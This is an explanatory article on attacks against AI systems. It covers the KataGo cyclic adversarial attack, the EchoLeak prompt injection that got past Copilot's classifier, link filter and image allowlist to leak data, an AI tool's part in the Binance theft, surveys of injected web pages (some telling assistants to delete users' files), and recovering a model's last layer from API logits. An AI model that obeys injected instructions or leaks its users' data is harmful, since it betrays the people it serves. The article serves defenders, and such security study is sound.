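# Hacking and tampering with AI systems: how much of the internals an attacker needs

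## The parts of a deployed AI system and what an attacker can reach

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The attacks range from typing a message into a public chatbot to stealing an entire model, and they need very different amounts of access. Hiding a model's internals stops attacks that require seeing them, but it does little against attacks that work from outside, so the owner needs other defences against those.

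A model consists of a design and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and afterwards they determine how the model responds to any input. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service.

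### One request and the parts it passes

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and draft a reply. The request first reaches an application, ordinary software that the company wrote or bought. The application combines the request with standing instructions, the earlier conversation and perhaps some documents from a database to form the text the model will receive. It sends this text as one query through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model and receive answers. The provider's servers then check the account, count the usage and often screen the text for forbidden content.

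The model is stored as one or more files. A server copies the weights from them into the memory of the processors that run the model, usually graphics processors (GPUs). The server splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The server picks a token, usually one with a high score, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The customer normally gets back only the text, though some APIs also return a few of the scores.

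Sometimes the model's answer is a request to use a tool, such as searching a mailbox or running a program. The application carries out the request with whatever permissions the company gave it, then adds the result to the next query. Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same layout for company chatbots: an orchestration library, a language model, external applications, and outside sources such as documents, databases and the web. Most of these parts are outside the model, so someone who can write to the database can influence the answers without access to the weights.

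Before deploying a system, a developer gathers text, much of it from the public web, trains a base model on it, and then fine-tunes that model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer also uses other people's code, and often another firm's base model. Anything that goes wrong during this process is already in the weights when the first customer sends a query.

### Who can read and change each part

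Seeing part of a system (read access) and changing it (write access) are separate, and people involved with a model can have unusual combinations of the two. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey by Duddu, He and colleagues of how attackers might join forces, distinguishes eight roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. For a deployed language model, five vantage points cover most cases.

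| Who | Can normally read | Can normally change | Can reach only through a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without an account | Documentation, and the weights if they are public | Web pages and documents that a model may later read or learn from | The application, the API, the stored files |
| Customer | Answers, sometimes a few scores | Their own queries, and fine-tuning examples where the service allows them | Other customers' data, the provider's weights |
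| Supplier of data, code or a base model | Whatever it supplies | The same, before delivery | The buyer's finished system |
| Another tenant of the same machine | Nothing belonging to its neighbour | Nothing belonging to its neighbour | Traces of the neighbour's computation, bits in shared memory |
| Insider | Weights, training data or logs, depending on the job | The same, depending on the job | Whatever the job does not cover |

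An outsider with no account and no view of the model can still change its future training data by editing a public page. A paying customer may be unable to make any lasting change, despite seeing far more of the model's behaviour.

What a tenant can reach depends on the hardware. Cloud companies rent parts of one machine to several customers and rely on software and chips to keep them apart. Duddu and colleagues describe two ways this separation can fail. In a side-channel attack, the attacker uses physical or system-level leakage to learn a model's architecture and some of its weights. In fault injection, the attacker exploits a hardware weakness to cause errors in the model's computation or stored weights, which can lower its accuracy or produce a specific mistake the attacker wants.

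Attackers can also pool what they have. Someone searching for an input that fools a model sends many queries that fail, and usually throws the results away. Duddu and colleagues point out that those queries and answers are worth buying for a second attacker who wants to train a copy of the model. Assessing each person's access separately will therefore underestimate the risk.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

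The usual vocabulary for levels of access appears in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks. They sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On knowledge they set out three levels:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture and its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training.
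- In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal knowledge or none. The attacker may be able to send queries but knows nothing else about how the developer trained the model.
- Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. An attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

Taken literally, this makes anyone who downloads an open-weight model a grey-box attacker if the model's training data are secret. Common usage is looser, and in the cases that follow, "white-box" means that the attacker can see all of a model's design and weights, whether or not they can see the training data.

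Vassilev and colleagues rightly separate what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do. For predictive systems, which classify or forecast, their list of capabilities includes control of the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, as well as query access. An attacker who controls some training data and some later inputs can plant and trigger a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, without seeing the model's weights.

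Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, object that the labels still combine two things: what the attacker knows about the model and what the interface discloses. Their survey of work up to the start of August 2026 covers 25 studies of attacks on privacy and model secrecy that use explanations, the extra output some services return to show why a model answered as it did. Papers apply the term "black-box" both to services that return only a label and to services that return the full gradient, which is how much the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. Both kinds of service hide the model's weights, but the second discloses much more.

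The number of queries an attacker needs to recover a model depends on what each query returns. Suppose a model multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight, then adds the results and a constant: *f(x) = w·x + b*. The gradient of *f* with respect to *x* is *w*, so a single query that returns the gradient reveals every weight. If queries return only the numerical output *f(x)*, the attacker needs *d* + 1 well-chosen queries to solve for *w* and *b*. If they return only a yes-or-no label, the attacker needs even more. For a small image-recognition network, Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment that reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Calling a service that returns gradients "white-box" would also be wrong, since nobody has opened the model file.

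They propose describing each attack by six things: its goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the form of the predictions, how the attacker obtains explanations, any data the attacker already holds, and the number of queries together with whether later ones adapt to earlier answers. This is clumsy in conversation, and the three short labels will surely stay in use. But the objection to them applies well beyond explanations. Calling a language model "black-box" gives little information unless one adds whether its API returns only text or logits too. That detail determines whether some forms of model extraction (learning a model's weights, design or abilities from its answers) are possible.

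### Copying a system, changing it, or making it misbehave once

NIST groups attackers' goals by the kind of harm: loss of availability, integrity or privacy and, for generative systems, misuse. This grouping is awkward for questions of access because integrity covers both a lasting change to a model and a single input that fools it, and copying a model counts as a breach of privacy. Grouping goals by what the attacker wants to end up with is more useful here.

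An attacker who wants to copy a model needs only read access to its weights or a large number of its answers. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so its owner may never notice. Changing the model requires write access to the weights or to something that shapes them, such as training data or a supplier's base model. The change affects everyone who relies on the model and lasts until someone finds it. To make the system misbehave once, an attacker only needs to get an input to it. This doesn't change the model, but it can still do serious damage if the model has tools that send money or delete files.

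Achieving one aim can also help an attacker achieve another. With a copy of the model, the attacker can practise privately, without rate limits or logs, and an input that works on the copy may also work on the original.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the trouble with secret weights

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and its users must be able to change it at will. Security engineers still treat this as a basic rule because designs leak through staff, manuals and captured equipment, and replacing a design takes much longer than replacing a key.

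A closed model's weights differ from a secret key in two ways. First, stolen weights are valuable in themselves, so the thief's copy still works after the owner trains a replacement, which may be very expensive. A stolen key is useless once the owner changes it. Second, changing a key defeats attacks that relied on the old one, but new weights from a similar training process often have the same weak spots.

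A model that was secure in Kerckhoffs's sense would withstand an attacker who knew everything about it. No widely used machine learning method has been proven secure in this sense. Vassilev and colleagues note that most defences are used because they seem to work in practice, so a new technique may defeat them. They also explain that white-box testing is useful because it measures a system against the worst possible attacker. Secrecy can still help by making attacks harder, but it is a poor defence on its own, mainly because attacks developed on one model can transfer to another.

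An attack transfers when someone finds it with good access to one system and then uses it on another system, or in another setting, without that access. The first system is often a stand-in that the attacker trained to imitate the target. Duddu and colleagues report that these attacks transfer better when the stand-in is closer to the target in behaviour, architecture and training data. One of the clearest demonstrations comes from the board game Go.

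### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, enclose territory, and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019 and which was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the attack. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Search is measured in visits, and with more visits per move KataGo looks ahead more and plays better.

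The attackers chose to work with what they called grey-box access. They could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they did not use the weights, even though KataGo is open source. They also had snapshots from earlier in KataGo's training, which its developer had published. NIST's definitions might class the queries alone as "black-box", which lends some support to the complaint about labels.

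Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new network, starting from random weights, by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the new program searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an early, weak snapshot of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

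The first program this produced beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which exploited a quirk of the scoring rules, and it took only 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. A hard-coded rule about passing stopped the trick completely, and the program then lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then repeated the attack against the repaired KataGo and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new attacking program draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's network misjudges whether such rings are safe. For most of a typical game, it estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at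 which the researchers judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players. Against the unrepaired version, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games, and it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour per move. Training the attacking program took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The attacking program is not good at Go. Human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo because it exploits one particular mistake.

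The attack at first seemed to transfer poorly to other Go programs. With no further training, the attacking program beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, and these opponents answered differently. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong amateur whom it calls a Go expert, studied the program's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players later used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the closed program FineArt. Wang and colleagues needed extensive access and the equivalent of about six years on a single GPU to find the weakness, but the people who used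 it later needed neither, because they had learned an idea they could adapt to each opponent.

### How the defences have fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions containing rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

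That pattern has held since. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each:

- KataGo's own practice on ring positions had more than doubled by the end of 2023. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.
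- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a KataGo that beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. The attacker from the last round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, with about a quarter of the computing that the defence had used.
- A new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to a retrained version of the original attacker. Even the original, with no retraining, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

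The transformer result is evidence against the idea that training new weights protects a system the way changing a key does. The architecture, weights and practice games were all new, but the transformer had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may rarely explore the positions that expose the weakness. The defences made attacks harder. One attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known, fixed attack was also easy, but an attacker who can query the repaired system and train again is harder to stop.

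A design that combines transformer layers with KataGo's type of network has done somewhat better. *ResTNet* (2024) reports a large drop in the cyclic attack's success rate from an average of 70.44%. But according to the paper's later version, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), the test used the existing attacking program on openings that already contained a ring. A newly trained attacker, the kind that broke the other defences, is a harder test.

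KataGo moved to transformers in 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. There is no known public test of the new networks against a freshly trained cyclic attacker, so it is unclear whether they still have the flaw. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, still lists circular groups among the things that are difficult for Go programs.

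A recent match gives a sense of how large the flaw was. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Korean news report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). He had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and won the second game by protecting that lead, according to the Chinese report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). An amateur who knew about the rings could give KataGo a head start of nine stones and still win, though the comparison is loose because the versions and time limits differ.

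### Six questions for each case

This attack can be compared with attacks on language models by asking what the attacker read and changed, what resources the attack took, what it achieved, how it was detected, and what fixed it. KataGo's attackers changed nothing in the system and only placed stones, as any player may. The flaw became known because the people who found it published it, after enthusiasts and professionals had used the program constantly for three years without exploiting it. An owner who watched only KataGo's own estimate of its chances would usually have seen nothing wrong until the ring was almost lost.

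## Hijacking a deployed assistant through the text it reads

KataGo's attackers could query the program's network as often as they liked, whereas an outsider usually can't query a company's AI assistant at all. But anyone can email the company's employees, and the assistant may read the email. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The material could be an email, a web page, a shared document or, for a coding agent, the files that come with a downloaded model.

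*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro on attacks that make a model drop its assigned task or reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could override a chatbot's rules. This indirect form is more worrying for companies because the attacker never has to use the chatbot, since an innocent user brings the text to it.

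### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions and drafts text using a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built an attack that could extract data from Copilot using a single email from an outsider. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. It scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, a critical rating, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

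The attack put at risk any data Copilot could draw on, which United Nations University's *the silent threat lurking in microsoft 365 copilot* lists as emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. But Copilot can read only what the employee using it can read, so an email to a junior salesperson would not have exposed the chief executive's files. The attack was also limited to material that Copilot had pulled into the conversation.

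As Reddy and Gujral describe it, the outsider sends an employee what looks like a normal business message. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search for relevant material turns up that message along with internal documents. The instructions in the message lead the model to put confidential details into a web address and include it in the answer. The employee's software then loads the address automatically, as if fetching a picture, which sends the details to the attacker's server. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee only has to use Copilot, without opening a link or an attachment.

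The attack got past all three of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections, but it missed the email because Aim Labs had worded it as a request to its human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere on request. Only the first failure had much to do with AI; the other two were ordinary web security mistakes that let the misled model leak data.

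Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on June 11. The changes that Reddy and Gujral describe are all in the software around the model. Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop it from using outside emails in some contexts.

The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but by "real-world" they mean that it worked on a commercial product. "First" also needs qualifying, because the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described EchoLeak on his blog as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in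 that it needed no click, whereas the earlier attacks stole data once the user clicked a link.

### Why the attacker did not need the weights

The model receives the application's standing instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens. It is trained to follow instructions, but must infer from wording and position which parts of the sequence are instructions and which are content to process. It may therefore follow a sentence in an email that reads like a request from the user.

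Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a form meant for a name or an address. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that this kind of strict checking doesn't carry over to language models, because their instructions and data are both free-form natural language. No grammar separates a sentence that makes a request from one that reports a request.

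The attacker's task is thus more like writing a convincing letter than finding a numerical weak point in the weights. Seeing the weights might help with the wording, but EchoLeak depended at least as much on knowledge of the surrounding software, such as which links the filter missed and which addresses the browser allowed. An outsider can't query the victim's Copilot, but Microsoft sells the same product to other businesses, so an attacker could presumably practise on their own account. Pelrine similarly took an attack on one copy of KataGo and used it against bots that other people ran.

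### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Binance's first account of the theft, published on November 3, mostly describes ordinary hacking.

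In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked a malicious search ad and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool that programmers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew what his job was and who he worked with. In September they invented a company and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews they asked him to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malware that the computer's security tools missed.

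*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On October 20 the attackers took over the computers of two wallet engineers, one of them the engineer from June. On his computer they found a token that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they logged in to the other engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials and ran a script that started the theft. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent out 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and other currencies followed.

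An internal alert about large transfers set off Binance's response, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, partly because Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the permissions the attackers had given themselves. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

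The attackers used the AI tool in only one step of this sequence. On October 20, they used this internal Binance tool from the second engineer's computer, which they already controlled, to compromise the two wallet engineers' machines. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Press accounts of the investigation contain nothing about what the tool did, what permissions it had, or whether the attackers used prompt injection. The attackers may have just typed requests as the engineer whose computer they controlled, and the tool may have worked as designed. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, calls the tool "hijacked", which fairly describes the outcome but doesn't explain how it happened.

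Landymore's headline also cites "vibe coding", or programming by describing to an AI what one wants, as a cause. The engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked the advertisement, but he downloaded a fake copy of Homebrew, and an advertisement for almost any popular developer software could have been used instead.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, none of which needed a model. Segal sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in how companies read the case, but his list closely matches Binance's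 account. An attacker who already controlled one engineer's computer might have reached the other two without the AI tool, and the public record has too little detail to show whether the tool was essential or merely convenient.

His main advice, which also doesn't involve AI, is that engineers should run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. That would have contained the September assignment even if the engineer suspected nothing.

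### How real attackers behave

Much academic work on fooling models uses gradients, which an attacker can get exactly only with white-box access or from a service that returns them. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and five other researchers from universities and industry could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients, according to a summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

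The claim still has support in at least one field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats it. It argues that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that these detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries, so simple, blind changes to network traffic are more practical. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since attackers rarely publish their methods and a victim may never learn how someone made a malicious input. The reasoning also applies less well to language models, because anyone can download an open-weight model, use its gradients to build an attack, and try that attack on another model.

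Prompt injection requires no gradients, and recent surveys suggest that most people who attempt it do so crudely. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, one of the first large-scale surveys, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. A few templates accounted for most cases, so people are mainly copying one another. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

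Many pages had aims other than theft, such as disrupting AI systems, manipulating someone's reputation, protecting their own content from AI or detecting visiting bots. The targets included search systems, customer-support agents and hiring software. A count of injections includes both thieves and site owners who plant text to keep crawlers from copying their articles, because both use the same technique.

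Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models comply with such text. They ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models, giving them the pages in four formats. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. That rate is low for a single attempt, but keeping a page online costs almost nothing, and thousands of automated systems may read it.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 in *AI threats in the wild*, a study based on Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched the archive for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. It mostly found individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. A few pages tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's machine, but Google thought these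 simple attempts were unlikely to work. Malicious cases were few to begin with, but they rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

Neither survey could have detected EchoLeak, because both covered web pages and a targeted email attack leaves nothing on the public web. Common Crawl also omits sites that require a login, which excludes most social media. The surveys are good evidence of what any assistant might encounter on public web pages, but not of attacks on a chosen company.

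Criminals appear to be taking more interest. In August 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. Two months later, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). These emails are closer to EchoLeak than anything in the web surveys is. Researchers' attacks, however, remain well ahead of those the surveys found. In July 2026, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Their targets ranged from a browser assistant to an agent's stored memory.

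### Training, separation and limits

Developers can train models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, and an informal test suggests that this helps a good deal. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email the author's assistant and make it reveal the contents of a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and had a few lines of security instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some of them fairly sophisticated, but none got the assistant to reveal the secret.

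Irarrázaval was less worried after his test, but it made attacks harder than they would be in normal office use. He had told the assistant not to reply to emails, so most participants learned nothing from a failed attempt. After about 500 emails, the assistant recorded in its memory that a security exercise was probably under way. Until he changed the set-up, it also sometimes read several emails together, and one obvious attack made it more likely to treat the others as suspect. When Aim Labs attacked Copilot, by contrast, the attack was one plausible message among many, and Copilot was meant to use what it read. Irarrázaval expects smaller or less capable models to do worse, which fits the results from Khodayari and colleagues.

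Another approach is to separate trusted text from untrusted text. In the mild form, the application puts labels around outside material and tells the model never to follow instructions inside them. Structure seems to help, since models in experiments by Khodayari and colleagues complied with embedded instructions less often when the format preserved the structure of the page. But the labels reach the model as more tokens in the same sequence, and the model's tendency to respect them is learned, so it isn't guaranteed to hold against a cleverly worded email.

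Reddy and Gujral also recommend a stricter form, in which the application never puts outside emails and a user's internal documents in the same prompt. Ordinary software can enforce that rule whatever the model does. But it makes the assistant less useful, since many questions at work, such as "what did the supplier say about our order?", need both.

Used alone, filters that search incoming text for injections are the weakest of these measures, because an attacker can keep rewording an injection until it gets through, as Aim Labs did with Microsoft's classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

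That result makes a strong case for limiting what an assistant can do after someone has misled it. Willison calls access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An assistant with all three can leak data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. For Copilot, the way to send data out was the easiest to remove, since an assistant that summarises email has little need to load pictures from unknown servers. Microsoft had tried to block it with a list of approved addresses, but the list had a gap. An engineer can find and permanently close a gap like that, but nobody can yet do the same for a model's susceptibility to persuasive text.

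Blocking the routes by which data can leave does not stop an instruction to delete files or make a payment, because that damage happens inside the system. The company has to limit the action itself, either by withholding permission or by requiring a person to approve each use. Binance's tool could evidently help someone at one engineer's computer gain control of two others, and few assistants need that much access. Tighter permissions would have helped whether the attackers had tricked the model or simply asked it.

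## Recovering one layer of a commercial model from its answers

EchoLeak gave an attacker a way to reach a company's documents but didn't target the model. A paying customer can attack the model itself, because every answer is calculated from its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's API for less than $20. Theirs was the first attack to extract precise information of this kind from a commercial language model.

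Attacks like this one aim at exact extraction, which means recovering a model's weights or building a copy that gives the same output for every input. Distillation aims only for similar abilities, by training a second model on the original's answers.

### What the last layer does

A language model turns a prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. The vector's length, *h*, is the model's width. The last layer converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It stores *h* weights for each token and calculates the token's score by multiplying each weight by the matching number in the vector and adding the results. The equation is *z = Wg*, where *g* is the final vector, *W* is a table of weights with one row per token, and *z* is the list of scores.

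A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its 32,000 scores all depend on the same 8,192 numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

A made-up model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens shows the consequence:

| Token | Weights | Scores for prompt 1, vector (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 2, vector (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 3, vector (5, 0) |
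|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| please | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| stop | (−1, 3) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Suppose a customer can see the scores but not the weights or the vectors. In every row, the third score is twice the first minus the second, because the vector (5, 0) is twice (3, 1) minus (1, 2) and the last layer preserves that mixture in the scores. Any vector of two numbers is some mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2), so every new prompt will produce a set of scores that is a mixture of the first two sets. Five scores could vary in five independent directions, but these vary in only two, so the customer knows that the width is 2.

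With a real model, the attacker collects more answers than the model's width and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors distort the count, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the answers vary in each direction. The variation drops sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions because its normalisation step removes one.

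In tests on six open models, the attack recovered the width to within one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where it measured 757 instead of the actual 768. Inspecting the model directly showed that it uses only 757 directions.

### What "up to symmetries" leaves unknown

The customer in the example still doesn't know the weights. They could treat the first two sets of scores as the weights, giving "yes" the pair (3, 1), "no" the pair (1, 2), and so on down the table. A model with those weights and the internal vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) would produce the same scores for the three prompts, and the customer couldn't distinguish it from the real model with any further query.

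The same holds at any width. Multiplying *W* by any invertible table *G* with *h* rows and *h* columns, then undoing the change in the internal vectors, leaves every score the same: *(WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg*. A change that doesn't affect any output is called a symmetry. Recovering the layer "up to symmetries" means the attacker gets *WG* without knowing *G*. In a model the size of LLaMA 65B, *W* has about 262 million weights and *G* has about 67 million unknown numbers.

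This does not change the relations between tokens. In both versions of the made-up model, the weights for "maybe" are the sum of those for "yes" and "no".

### The results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores, so they reconstructed it using features that OpenAI and Google offered. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models.

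The researchers recovered the whole last layer of ada for about $4 and of babbage for about $12. OpenAI had never published the models' widths, but confirmed that the recovered values of 1,024 and 2,048 were correct. After the researchers allowed for the symmetries, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models.

For gpt-3.5-turbo, a more capable model used in ChatGPT, they measured the width but, for security reasons, did not extract the weights. They estimated that recovering the layer would cost under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and about $8,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. OpenAI asked them not to publish the width. That same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had discovered the leak independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.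 Their queries cost less than $1,000.

A model's width is useful to a competitor because it tends to correlate with the model's total size. The last layer, which the attack recovers, holds only about 0.4% of the weights in LLaMA 65B and about 1.9% in the smaller LLaMA 7B. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer.

### Why the other layers stayed hidden

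The last layer is linear, so mixing two internal vectors mixes their scores in the same proportions. This rule fails for the earlier layers because they include nonlinear steps. One common step, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Given 3 and −3, it returns 3 and 0, which average 1.5, but given their average, 0, it returns 0. Counting independent directions therefore no longer reveals the earlier weights, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past a single layer.

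In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argues that a cleverer method wouldn't recover the missing information, because the answers don't contain it. Khilar built a toy model with a width of 64 whose inputs varied in only 8 dimensions. One table of weights beneath the last layer had 2,048 entries, and 87.5% of the possible ways to change it had no effect on any output. Khilar could also change the layer's size without changing any answers, by adding neurons that cancelled each other out.

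This need not stop an attacker who wants a working copy, because the attacker can give any value to weights that never affect an output. The toy model's inputs were also very restricted, and Khilar leaves open whether a similar result holds for realistic models. For now, the main obstacle is that nobody has a practical method for recovering the weights that do affect a large language model's outputs.

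### How OpenAI and Google responded

The researchers found the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs, according to their blog post of the same title (2024). In December they warned every company they knew to be vulnerable, along with several others that might be open to a variant of the attack. After the standard 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. The researchers then published their work, after deleting the data they had taken from OpenAI's models.

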